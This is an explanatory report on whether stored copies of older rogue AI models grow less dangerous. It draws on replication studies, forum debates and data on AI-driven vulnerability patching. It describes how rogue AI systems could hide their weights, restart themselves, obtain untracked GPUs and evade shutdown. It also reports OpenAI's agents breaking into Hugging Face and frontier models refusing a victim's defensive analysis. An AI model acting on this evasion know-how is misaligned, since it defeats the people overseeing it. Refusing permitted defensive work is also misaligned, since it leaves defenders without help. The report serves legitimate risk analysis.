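# How fast stored copies of older rogue AI models lose their threat

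## Stored copies of AI models and what it means for their threat to fade

A modern AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a program whose behaviour comes almost entirely from a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers adjust them repeatedly until the model's output fits the training data. The weights are stored in ordinary files, which anyone with access can copy. Switching a model off stops the machines that were computing with the weights, but it does not delete the files or any copies made earlier.

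Suppose a harmful AI system has escaped its operators' control, and they shut down every machine it was running on. Its weights may survive on a disk, and a person or a program could start the model again a month or ten years later. One argument, debated in AI safety since 2024, holds that such copies grow harmless on their own because the world's defences improve while the stored file stays the same. The counterargument is that an old model can come back better equipped than when it was stored. Which effect is larger depends partly on evidence and partly on what "harmless" means, since the word covers at least three different claims.

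### What the file contains and what it lacks

The research organisation RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could protect their weights from theft and explained why a thief would target them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated thousands of GPU-years (GPUs are the chips that do most AI computing) and a reported $78 million. Someone who has the weights can skip the training and needs only the model's architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture is the plan for how the weights combine into a working model, and RAND notes that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Inference is the work of running a finished model. RAND put its cost at less than $0.005 per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so GPT-4's reported training budget would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

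Running one of the largest AI models is harder than the price per token suggests, and it costs much more than storing a copy. A model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single consumer hard disk. For the model to run at a useful speed, though, its weights have to be in the fast memory of GPUs. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of this memory, so loading the model would take 25 of them. Running it would also require inference software to spread the calculation across the chips.

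A model loaded onto GPUs only produces text. To act in the world, it needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe a typical harness, which they call scaffolding, built at METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning and then its next action. The harness carries out the action, for instance by running a command or operating a web browser, adds the action and its result to the text the model sees, and starts the next round. Their simplest harness did little more than this. A more elaborate one also let the model hand subtasks to fresh instances of itself, so two agents with the same GPT-4 weights had different actions available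 to them.

Stored weights do not decay. Disks fail, but a digital copy is identical to its original, so a model restored after ten years performs the same calculation as on the day it was saved. In those ten years, however, software companies will have fixed flaws, websites will have changed their login procedures, defenders will have learned new warning signs, and better chips and harnesses will have come on sale. The model's knowledge stops at the end of its training, so it is out of date at first, though a harness with web access can partly update it.

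In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that a change in the setting where a model runs can alter its risk considerably even if its capabilities stay the same. They judge risk along four dimensions: the deployment environment, the source of the threat, the model's enabling capability and the resilience of society. Only capability is a property of the model, and even that depends on more than the weights. Kinniment and colleagues list three ways in which more dangerous agents could arise from the same base model: fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), better harnesses and prompts, and tools that other people build to help models use their services. They warn that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a given model. A safety test from the year a model went into storage measures how the model performed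 with the harness and internet available at the time.

### Rogue AI and the reservoir

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of any person or organisation. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) also counts systems that pursue goals people did not intend, which would include a misbehaving model that its owner can still switch off. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the much narrower definition of loss of control from Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which nobody controls the system and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. That definition excludes too much for this report, which also needs to cover stored copies that would be easy to stop today.

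A dormant copy is a stored set of weights that is not running. It makes no plans and does no harm until a person or a machine runs it, so its threat depends on what it could do from then on.

The AI system itself could have left this machine behind. Gruetzemacher describes a case where a rogue system splits its weights across many consumer devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news. When the program detects that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, it sends the stored model a prompt the system wrote in advance, and the model runs again across the same devices. This is a thought experiment, and Gruetzemacher concedes that the computing load and delays might be excessive. He also thinks it likely that once containment ends, the threat returns at nearly its former size. That seems right for a restart soon after the shutdown, when little else has changed, but we can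 conclude much less from it about a restart five years later.

The reservoir is the set of all dormant copies from which a rogue AI could be restarted. It includes copies that an AI system hid for itself, as well as stolen and leaked models. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run, are probably the largest part of the reservoir. Tse and colleagues call such releases one-directional because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards in open weights are relatively easy to remove. Whoever removes them can pass the altered version on, so the reservoir holds modified models as well as originals. The developer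 cannot see where any of these copies went, and in practice nobody can count them or show that none remain.

It is debatable how much of this applies to rogue AI rather than to criminals using models. Tse and colleagues deliberately leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, though they would add it if such evidence appeared. But their judgement is about the decision to publish a model, and a copy already in circulation can be restarted whether or not publishing it was a mistake.

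Most copies in the reservoir are of models no longer considered advanced. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, and RAND's definition also ties the term to when a model was developed. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 and no longer is, but its weights can still do everything they could do then. A model can fall behind the frontier without losing its ability to cause harm, so the argument that the threat from old copies fades also has to show why falling behind makes them less dangerous.

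### Autonomous replication and adaptation

For a restarted copy to become a lasting problem without human help, it would have to keep itself running. Kinniment and colleagues gave this ability its standard description under the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. An AI system has it to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
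- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escaping from the developer off the list, so that the threshold would still be useful if somebody had leaked or stolen the weights. A dormant copy is in that position. It is already outside the developer's control, and its new owner may have retrained it to be more dangerous.

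They tested four agents, three built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks that they considered easier than ARA. The tasks included finding a password in a file system, installing an open model on a rented server, writing a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine restarts, and stealing a student's login with a phishing email (the student had agreed to take part). When a model refused on ethical grounds, a human overseer edited the refusal into consent, because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness. Ability is the right thing to measure for stored weights, because someone can easily train refusals away.

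The agents completed only the easiest tasks. In the phishing attempt, the GPT-4 agent took more than a hundred actions with almost no human intervention, but it personalised its email using research on a different person with the same name as the target. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from capable of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They did not rule it out for the next generation of models, and they expected that fine-tuning could turn the models they had tested into much more competent agents.

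The 2023 results are now a historical baseline. Separate papers, including *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), study the step in which a model copies itself to a new machine. In May 2026 Robert Wiblin, of the 80,000 Hours podcast, discussed a METR report which found that models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic could start "minimal rogue deployments" inside the companies that built them. This is a real change from 2023, but a deployment inside an AI company runs on computers that the company has already bought and powers. A copy restarted elsewhere has to find its own computers and power, so the finding is only weak evidence about whether a rogue system could earn enough to cover its costs outside the company.

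ARA matters because of the scale at which a system could operate. Kinniment and colleagues point out that assessing the threat requires considering what a system could accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, which might earn money, speed up their own computation, fine-tune themselves or train more capable successors. At that scale, even crude activities such as blackmail and ransomware (malicious software that locks data until the victim pays) could do significant damage.

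### Three meanings of "harmless"

In the simplest sense, an old model's threat has faded when the model can no longer do serious damage to anyone. This sense concerns its absolute threat, which is the harm it could do if someone ran it today with current chips and harnesses, against current defences.

A weaker claim is that the old model adds no threat, because newer models already allow everything it allows. If H(S) is the most harm possible with a set S of available models, then the absolute threat of an old model *m* is H({*m*}), and its added threat is H(S ∪ {*m*}) − H(S), where S contains the newer models. The added threat can be zero even when the absolute threat is large. Tse and colleagues use this reasoning when they weigh the benefits of openness against its marginal risks, which are the risks a release adds to those already present.

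Which models belong in S depends on the danger being considered. If the danger is criminals using AI as a tool, S includes any newer model they can download or trick into helping. If the danger is a rogue AI acting on its own, S excludes newer models that stay under their owners' control, because they are no substitute for it and may well be used for defence. An old copy could therefore increase the risk from rogue AI even if it adds nothing to the risk from crime.

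The remaining claim is that a restarted copy could not build its numbers back up. Copies cost money to run, and defenders find and stop some of them. A population of copies lasts only if each copy starts, on average, at least one replacement before it stops. Below that average, the population dies out however clever the copies are, much as an epidemic does when each patient infects fewer than one other person. The abilities that define ARA raise the average, while expensive computing and quick detection lower it. Nobody has measured it, and according to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

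A stored model's added threat can fall to zero while its absolute threat to some targets stays the same. In a hypothetical example, a model from 2024 can break into hospitals that run outdated software and lock their records for ransom. By 2026, several free models do this faster, so the old copy adds no threat. It also could not re-establish itself on its own, because it cannot rent a server without human help. But if a criminal runs it against a hospital that never updated its software, that hospital still loses its records, just as it would have in 2024.

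Gruetzemacher distinguishes a "nuisance rogue", which could do significant harm but is not hard to contain, from an "ARA swarm", a spread-out population of agents that are individually unsophisticated but collectively very difficult to eradicate. Members of such a swarm might each do little damage but easily regain lost ground.

### What changes around an old copy

Three developments reduce the threat from a stored copy. The first is patching, which repairs known software flaws that an old model could exploit. Patching is one form of hardening, which means any change that makes a system more difficult to attack, including limits on who has access to it. The second is better detection, as defenders study a model they have already encountered and whose weights they may also have. The third is competition from newer models, which may take the money and computing power that a restarted copy would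 need.

An old model's revival gain is the improvement it gets from cheaper computing, better tools and retraining. This gain can be large even though nobody changed the file while it was in storage.

These forces affect the three claims differently. The release of a stronger model can immediately reduce an old copy's added threat to zero, but it doesn't help the hospital with the outdated software. A patch helps the hospital only once someone there installs it. The defence lag is the time between a capability appearing at the frontier and a given target being defended at that level. It varies by target, so the same copy can be obsolete against a large bank but fully effective against a small clinic.

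## The argument that old copies become harmless, and the first replies

The debate about stored copies grew out of a wider debate about whether AI systems that copy themselves across the internet are a serious danger. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 31 May 2024, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that they are a serious danger and that safety researchers were neglecting them. He wrote that once someone leaks or publishes a model that can fund itself and evade shutdown, it will probably be too late to get rid of it.

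Segerie argued that if a GPU rents for $1 an hour, an AI agent that reliably earns $1 an hour can keep itself running, and one that earns more can pay for further copies. The number of copies would then grow roughly exponentially, although he expected it to level off at some point. Removing them would mean finding every one, because a single surviving copy could start the process over. Restarting all the machines at every cloud provider would not be enough, because people could download the weights and launch the model again, or the agent could "hibernate on local computers". Switching off the internet would halt the spread, but it would also halt the logistics that feed cities.

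Segerie had in mind a model that can alter itself enough to hide and resist shutdown. Even for such a model, he put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60%. He expected early versions to be much cruder and thought people could stop them if they disrupted society enough.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that rogue models would be at a growing disadvantage over time. They would live at the fringes of society and constantly have to fight off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading laboratories improve their models, "with far fewer computational resources". If they grew large enough to spend large sums of money, they would have to fool the police as well. Ngo thought that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, could do all this.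 For models around human level, he worried much more about the millions of copies that companies will deliberately put to work on sensitive tasks than about rogue ones.

Later in the thread he compared rogue AI to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing to build something far worse than nuclear weapons. North Korea could cause trouble, but the two countries would pull further and further ahead of it. The comparison supports Ngo's view of which danger deserves more attention. It gives less support to the idea that falling behind makes something harmless, since North Korea's nuclear weapons remain dangerous however far ahead its rivals get.

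### The argument in four premises

Ngo was giving his reasons for worrying less about rogue AI in general, and he did not set out an argument about stored files. A version that covers them needs four premises:

1. A stored model does not improve.
2. Frontier models keep improving.
3. Defenders use frontier models to find weaknesses, fix them and detect attacks.
4. Those defences reach the systems that the old model would attack or run on.

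If all four are true, a copy can do less harm the longer it stays in storage.

Premises 1 and 2 mainly concern the old copy's added threat, which shrinks as better models become available for the same harmful purpose. The argument needs premises 3 and 4, which connect progress at the frontier to the old model's targets, to show that its absolute threat shrinks too.

The argument also assumes that a strong defender beats a weaker attacker. This is not obvious, because a defender has to close every way in and an attacker needs only one. A forum post of August 2026 that defends a version of the argument concedes in a footnote that having more and better-equipped defenders is not enough to settle the matter, since the outcome also depends on how much there is to defend. The post relies on a procedure in which one frontier model repeatedly attacks a system and another repairs whatever the attacks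 expose, until the system resists them both and therefore anything weaker. This seems sound for flaws in software. It is less convincing for attacks on people, since improving a company's code does not make its employees less likely to give a password to a plausible caller.

Nearly everyone in the debate was writing about rogue agents that are running, not stored copies. A running model might retrain itself and keep up with the frontier for a while, whereas a stored copy falls behind from the first day. But a running model also uses GPUs, money and network connections, any of which can reveal it, while a stored copy uses none of these. Ngo's picture of a model under constant pursuit therefore doesn't apply to a dormant copy, which faces the world's defences only when someone restarts it. The copy would need to keep pace with the laboratories, as Ngo demands, if it were to rival them, but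 to lock a hospital's records it only has to be better than that hospital's defences.

### Getting better without retraining itself

Segerie's answer to Ngo challenges premise 1, that a stored model does not improve. Ngo had argued elsewhere that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design, so a population of rogue models would improve little through random variation. Segerie agreed, but expected people to design the improvements. Useful AI agents are worth a great deal of money, so open-source developers keep finding ways to prune models (remove the parts that contribute least), to distil them (train a smaller model to imitate a larger one) and to spread them over many machines. A rogue model could use these techniques without having helped to develop them.

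This objection applies even more strongly to dormant copies than to running ones. The developers publish their tools whether or not the old model is active, and whoever restarts it can choose from everything published in the meantime. But the same tools are available to defenders and for newer models, so they could raise an old copy's absolute threat without increasing its added threat.

Another commenter asked why a rogue model that is good at hacking would need to improve itself when it could steal the laboratories' progress. This is a reasonable question about a frontier model that has just escaped, but an old copy would have to use the skills it had when it was stored to break into some of the organisations with the best access to frontier models for their own defence. If those organisations take security seriously, the theft gets harder every year. They may not, however. One participant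 in the August 2026 discussion thought that AI companies had not yet reached the fourth of RAND's five levels of security for model weights.

A restarted copy with internet access may also have no need to steal a newer model, because it could download an open-weight one. Another August 2026 contributor suggested that self-spreading agents might search the machines they infect for a better model than their own, or for the access keys to a commercial one. The old weights would then only start the process, and the danger would come from the newer model running under the old one's instructions. Premise 1 would still be true of the old file, but it would be little help in judging the threat. The old model's ability would matter mainly at the beginning, when it has to get hold of its replacement.

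### Surviving without growing

Hjalmar Wijk, who worked on METR's tests of AI agents, made a more limited claim in the 2024 thread. He thought that rogue AIs of roughly human ability would be hard to shut down completely, even if the world made a concerted effort. This is an objection to premise 4, in particular to the idea that controls would reach every place a rogue model could run.

Wijk assumed that the agents had money and listed what else they would need: GPUs, somewhere to set them up, and a way to avoid the authorities. Many GPUs around the world, both gaming cards and data-centre chips, were already untracked, and many sellers asked hardly anything about the buyer. The agents could pay people to buy cards in shops, take deliveries through intermediaries or set up fake AI start-ups as customers. If the United States and its allies began to confiscate gaming cards, some other country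 might keep looser rules. The agents could house the GPUs in a data centre whose operator asks few questions, or in an ordinary office building. They could also divide into dozens or hundreds of separate cells with different security habits, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the next. Wijk pointed to insurgencies and hacker networks, which governments have struggled to eliminate despite heavy spending.

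Despite this claim, he did not expect rogue AIs to obtain even 5% of the world's GPUs, and he did not argue that these skills would let them take over or do significant damage. He also thought their position would worsen over time, as producers handled more and better GPUs with increasing care.

A dormant copy can survive more easily than Wijk supposed, because hiding a disk takes none of the effort of running a model. To restart the copy, however, its new operator or the copy itself would have to find GPUs available at the time. Wijk described "a world similar to the world of today", which was 2024. If he was right that controls would tighten, a copy restarted in 2034 would have fewer places to run than he described. His comment is therefore good evidence that stored copies will last, but weak evidence that a restarted copy could grow.

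Wijk added that if tests showed a model could not manage the security work needed to avoid shutdown, this would be a fairly strong argument that it posed no threat as a rogue agent. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he agreed, but pointed out that such a model could still do serious harm inside the laboratory, where its developers might give it wide access and few controls. A copy on a stranger's disk no longer has that access, which removes one of the ways a model of modest ability could be dangerous.

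It is also uncertain whether anyone would mount the concerted effort, which matters for premise 3, that defenders use the best tools they have. One 2024 commenter was about 60% confident that humanity would hunt down all autonomous AIs, and argued that the evidence could not justify more than about 70%. The commenter knew of no law against autonomous AI systems that otherwise obey the law. Shutting them all down would require the cooperation of dozens of countries, or hacking operations on foreign soil. And if the systems behaved like small companies and hurt nobody visibly, the public might not care. Another commenter argued that there would also be little incentive to search thoroughly for dormant copies, which, unlike running agents, commit no crimes for anyone to report.

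### Whether a world that can slow AI can also suppress rogue AI

The longest argument in the 2024 thread was about premise 2, that frontier models keep improving. A commenter who otherwise shared much of Ngo's scepticism pointed out that the world might want to pause that improvement. If AI proved very dangerous, governments and companies might agree to slow down, and rogue AIs that kept improving could overtake the laboratories.

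Ngo answered that rogue AIs would have so much less computing power that only a big slowdown could let them catch up. He expected that a world able to coordinate on a big slowdown could also coordinate on "massively throttling" rogue agents. He later made the stronger claim that a world that can pause AI development can easily do the same to rogue AI.

The commenter thought this was perhaps 60% likely to be true, but did not find that reassuring enough. Inspectors can find an AI company and shut it down because it has human employees, which a mostly autonomous AI project lacks. Such a project would also have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no illegal organisation has ever had. The commenter guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious attempt at a slowdown 20% less likely to work.

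Ngo replied that more labour makes rogue agents easier to detect, and that while their crimes might be hard to prevent, their payments for computing would be relatively easy to stop. The other side doubted that the payments would be easy to stop, because somebody would have to control the purchase and rental of servers with eight H100 chips each. One participant had rented three of them the week before without an identity check. Wijk estimated that for a ten-terabyte model spread over 20 such servers, a connection of one gigabyte per second between them would be borderline but probably fast enough, so the servers would not need the special high-speed links that AI data centres use.

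Ngo has the better case on whether rogue AIs would catch up with the frontier, but his critics are more convincing on whether those AIs would disappear, because the two questions involve different amounts of hardware. A rogue AI that wants to match the frontier has to train new models, and the leading laboratories use enormous data centres for that. A government that can enforce a pause on those laboratories can presumably find another site of similar size. Running an existing model takes much less hardware, 160 GPUs on Wijk's figures and fewer for a smaller model. A pause could stop all large-scale training without affecting clusters of that size.

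A slowdown also affects stored copies less than running ones. The worry in 2024 was that rogue AIs would advance while the laboratories stood still. A dormant copy doesn't advance either, so a pause only stops the gap between it and the newest models from widening, unless someone revives and retrains it during that time. Defenders could also keep installing the protections that existing models make possible. A pause in training would make the threat fade more slowly, by an amount that would have to be calculated, but would not reverse the decline.

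### The August 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed two years later, after an experiment made self-spreading AI less hypothetical. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) report building a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that uses an AI model to work out how to break into each one. In August a forum post presented the result as evidence that self-spreading AI agents now existed. A reply the next day took Ngo's side of the 2024 exchange and concluded that rogue agents of this kind are very unlikely to become an existential threat, meaning one that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

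The reply's author first pointed to the economic advantages of the frontier AI companies, which have capital, staff, institutional support and economies of scale, and already use a double-digit percentage of all AI computing power. A rogue agent that starts with less of everything would get lower returns from whatever it acquired. Even a frontier model that had just escaped with its weights would be among millions of copies of similar models, many of them doing security work. The author also argued that defenders could stop most rogue agents if they had to. Computing power good enough for frontier models is so valuable that its owners watch it closely, and if intruders took over a data centre, the owner could switch everything off, reset it and restart. The author forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models.

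This argument applies to stored copies better than most of the 2024 exchange does. In the discussion that followed, its author explained that it was mainly about rogue systems behind the frontier, which include old copies by definition. But the forecast is about a share of total computing power, and if the total keeps growing, 1% of it could one day be more than a whole laboratory had when the old model was new.

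The person who first posted about the worm objected that the agents were not in a race with frontier models. The poster argued that a worm can cause enormous damage if it is good only at breaking in, copying itself and avoiding detection, and that it steals its computing power while defenders have to pay for theirs. The reply's author called the point about skills the crux, and answered that how good a worm is at breaking in depends on what it has to break into, and that systems hardened by frontier models would defeat worms that run on weaker ones.

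On premise 4, several participants doubted that the hardening would go far enough. One noted that small models run on any computer with a decent graphics card. Owners of such machines often neglect them badly, unlike the owners of data centres, so the argument requires someone to secure an immense number of homes and offices. Another participant, who works in cyber security, estimated that at least two out of three companies could not withstand a targeted attack by a moderately skilled group for more than a few weeks, with hospitals among the worst. Most of the attacks this person sees use fixed scripts with no AI, and free tools that would find the worst problems go unused. This person worried more about Windows XP, an operating system from 2001, than about any new flaw that a frontier model might discover.

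That estimate is one person's impression, and that person's customers often call because attackers are already inside their systems. The writer says the estimate allows for this bias. Even if the true figure is half as high, a third of companies would be open to attackers who use no AI, and an old model restarted against them would have little trouble breaking in. Premise 4 is false today for those companies, and a better frontier model doesn't change that unless somebody uses it to defend them.

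Project Glasswing, which uses Anthropic's frontier model Mythos to look for security flaws, is one attempt to do so. The security worker understood it to concentrate on finding new flaws, whereas these companies need someone to fix old ones without interrupting their business. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may have to release their own AI agents onto the internet to act against hostile ones, as white blood cells act against infections. These agents could protect machines whose owners do nothing, which is where premise 4 is weakest, but they would have to work on other people's computers, often without permission. The commenter who raised the slowdown in 2024 had already suspected that a complete defence might require measures that organisations would refuse to take, including the use of AI agents that break the law.

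The reply's author named exceptions to the conclusion. AI companies might neglect security, test their systems badly or fail to look for hidden intruders, though the author considered these ordinary problems that their staff could fix. The author worried more about a rule barring the companies from deploying their frontier models. Without those models to secure the internet, rogue agents would no longer face superior opponents and could "take over the economy". The author wanted regulators to count this risk among the drawbacks of such a rule.

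A ban on deploying models is an exception to premise 3, and it is easy to confuse with the slowdown that Ngo discussed. A ban on training more capable models leaves defenders with the existing ones, which are still newer than the stored copies. A ban on deployment takes those models away from defenders, even if development continues in private, while the stored copies remain. A smaller version of the same problem could arise without a law. If a company reserves its best security model for selected customers, hospitals and small firms that aren't selected must defend themselves with an older one.

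One reader asked how much defensive deployment was taking place, citing the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In that case, a frontier developer had run its agents without enough supervision, and the most capable models involved were the attackers.

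## How fast patching removes what an old model can attack

A software flaw stays useful to an old model until someone finds it and reports it to the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it. Some machines have no owner who will ever install the patch. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than installing patches, so it can find a huge number of flaws without protecting many of the machines that an old copy could break into.

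### How long flaws stay hidden

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. In the 2017 RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined a private collection of zero-days. According to Federal Times (2017), the collection held more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and the public still did not know about 40% of them. The average life expectancy of a flaw was 6.9 years. A working exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in, took a median of 22 days to build.

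SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reported that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern that predicted which flaws would last. The Intercept (2017) noted that a flaw was no more likely to be fixed quickly if it was severe or in a widely available program.

If those lifetimes still held, a model that could exploit a hidden flaw when it was stored could often still exploit it several years later. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the collection was small and may not have been typical. Ablon and Bogart measured how long flaws took to become public, so they could have missed earlier discoveries that a spy agency kept secret.

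A bigger problem with using the figures today is that they come from a time when people, rather than AI models, searched for flaws. The risk that a flaw in the collection would come to light within its first 90 days was below 1%. Anthropic, which now finds flaws on a large scale, no longer expects one to stay private for months, because it increasingly sees different models find the same bug. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) quotes the company as saying "Neither assumption holds today" about the older belief that rediscovery is unlikely and that fixes move at human speed.

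Rediscovery especially helps defenders against old models. A model from 2026 can more easily find most of the flaws that a model from 2024 can find by itself, so those flaws should be among the first to be fixed. This only works if somebody uses the newer model to check the same software. A browser maker will do that, but probably nobody will do it for a clinic's booking system whose developer went out of business.

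### Whether old software runs out of flaws

If software has a limited number of flaws and defenders keep removing them, an old model should eventually have nothing left to find. Ozment and Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 flaws discovered over 7.5 years and worked out when each had entered the code. Of the 140, 87 (62%) were already in the version the study started with, and half of those 87 took at least 2.6 years to be discovered.

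The original code did get safer. People reported 58 of its flaws in the first half of the study and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, and only Musa's logarithmic model fit the reports acceptably. They used it to estimate that the rate of new reports fell from 0.051 a day to 0.024, and that about a third of the original flaws were still undiscovered at the end.

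The shape of that model matters for any long forecast. Under exponential decay, every halving takes the same time. In Musa's model, each halving takes twice as long as the one before:

rate(*t*) = *r* / (1 + *ct*)

Here *r* is the starting rate and *c* sets the speed of the decline. By Ozment and Schechter's estimates, the rate first halves in a little under seven years. If the same curve continued, the rate would not fall to a quarter of its starting value until about year 20. That extrapolation goes well past their data, but it shows why assuming a steady half-life may be too optimistic even for carefully maintained code.

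OpenBSD was also a favourable case. Eric Rescorla had earlier found no convincing decline in three of the four operating systems he examined, although Ozment and Schechter criticised the dates in his data. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* They concluded that both became more secure with age, but that today's developers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

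All these studies count only the flaws that people found, which depends on how hard and how well they looked, so software with few known flaws may still have many. In 2026, for example, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that this was more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6.

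The result is encouraging for those defending against stored copies. By the time Firefox 150 came out, a model much stronger than Opus 4.6 had already removed the flaws it could find in the browser, leaving fewer for a model at the level of Opus 4.6 to attack.

New code counteracts patching by adding flaws. Most later releases of OpenBSD added some, and two early ones had far more per line than the original code. One of those two may have had more because it introduced security features, which attracted attention. A mailing-list post by danakj (2024), *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, quotes a study of open-source software that found no evidence of developers introducing significantly fewer flaws over time. An old model can look for flaws in new code even though it has never seen that code before. How much it finds depends on whether newer models checked the code before release.

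### What AI flaw-finding has fixed so far

Project Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with about 50 partners, which used Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. OpenAI and Google have their own flaw-finding programmes, so Glasswing's counts cover only some of the flaws AI has found.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mythos had also flagged 23,019 possible flaws of all severities in open-source code. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those it had rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, and they had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the totals for all severities at 1,596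 reported and 97 patched.

Anthropic attributed the low number partly to timing, since most maintainers had received their reports less than 90 days earlier. It also acknowledged a bottleneck, because people have to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity, write a report and design a fix. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

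The backlog did not clear with more time. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the public ledger where Anthropic records its open-source findings. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 fixes in September. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 on 2 November, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings in between.

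The partners' results look better. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that Anthropic's own scans had found another 5,500 by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) adds that more than 9,300 patches had come out.

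| Date of count | What the count covers | Flaws | Fixed | Share fixed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws reported to open-source maintainers | 530 | 75 | 14% | Anthropic |
| 22 May 2026 | Flaws of all severities reported to open-source maintainers | 1,596 | 97 | 6% | Cloud Security Alliance |
| 8 September 2026 | All open-source findings, including unchecked ones | 26,153 | 202 | 0.8% | VulnCheck |
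| 6 October 2026 | Verified flaws from partners and Anthropic's scans | about 134,500 | over 9,300 | 7% | CNA, Punto Informatico |
| 2 November 2026 | All open-source findings, including unchecked ones | 37,966 | 217 | 0.6% | VulnCheck |

The rows count different things, so the percentages don't show a trend. The two lowest shares include tens of thousands of findings that no maintainer had received. The October figures come from 33 survey reports, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the true number of flaws to be at least five times higher.

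The ledger also seems to miss fixes. In September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 flaws as patched, while the ledger listed 202. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws) to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that something about the data was "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details.

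Some findings need no fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws and rated six more as low severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Checking is also slow. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws by 8 October.

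VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure, which goes too far given the undercounting and the partners' 9,300 patches. But Anthropic (2026) said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough when it announced further help for open-source projects and critical infrastructure in October.

The difference between partners and volunteers is probably the most useful finding for judging the threat from old copies. Companies that scanned their own code with Claude Security, a commercial tool, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They had staff and could change the code without asking anyone. Defences will therefore improve fastest where they were already good, and an old model will lose its well-defended targets long before its poorly defended ones.

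### Which defenders can use the strongest models

Hugging Face had security staff and a strong reason to act when OpenAI's agents broke into its network in July 2026, but it could not use the best American models to analyse the attack. Schneier's August essay *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic blocked the work because the companies restrict what their models will do in cyber security. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

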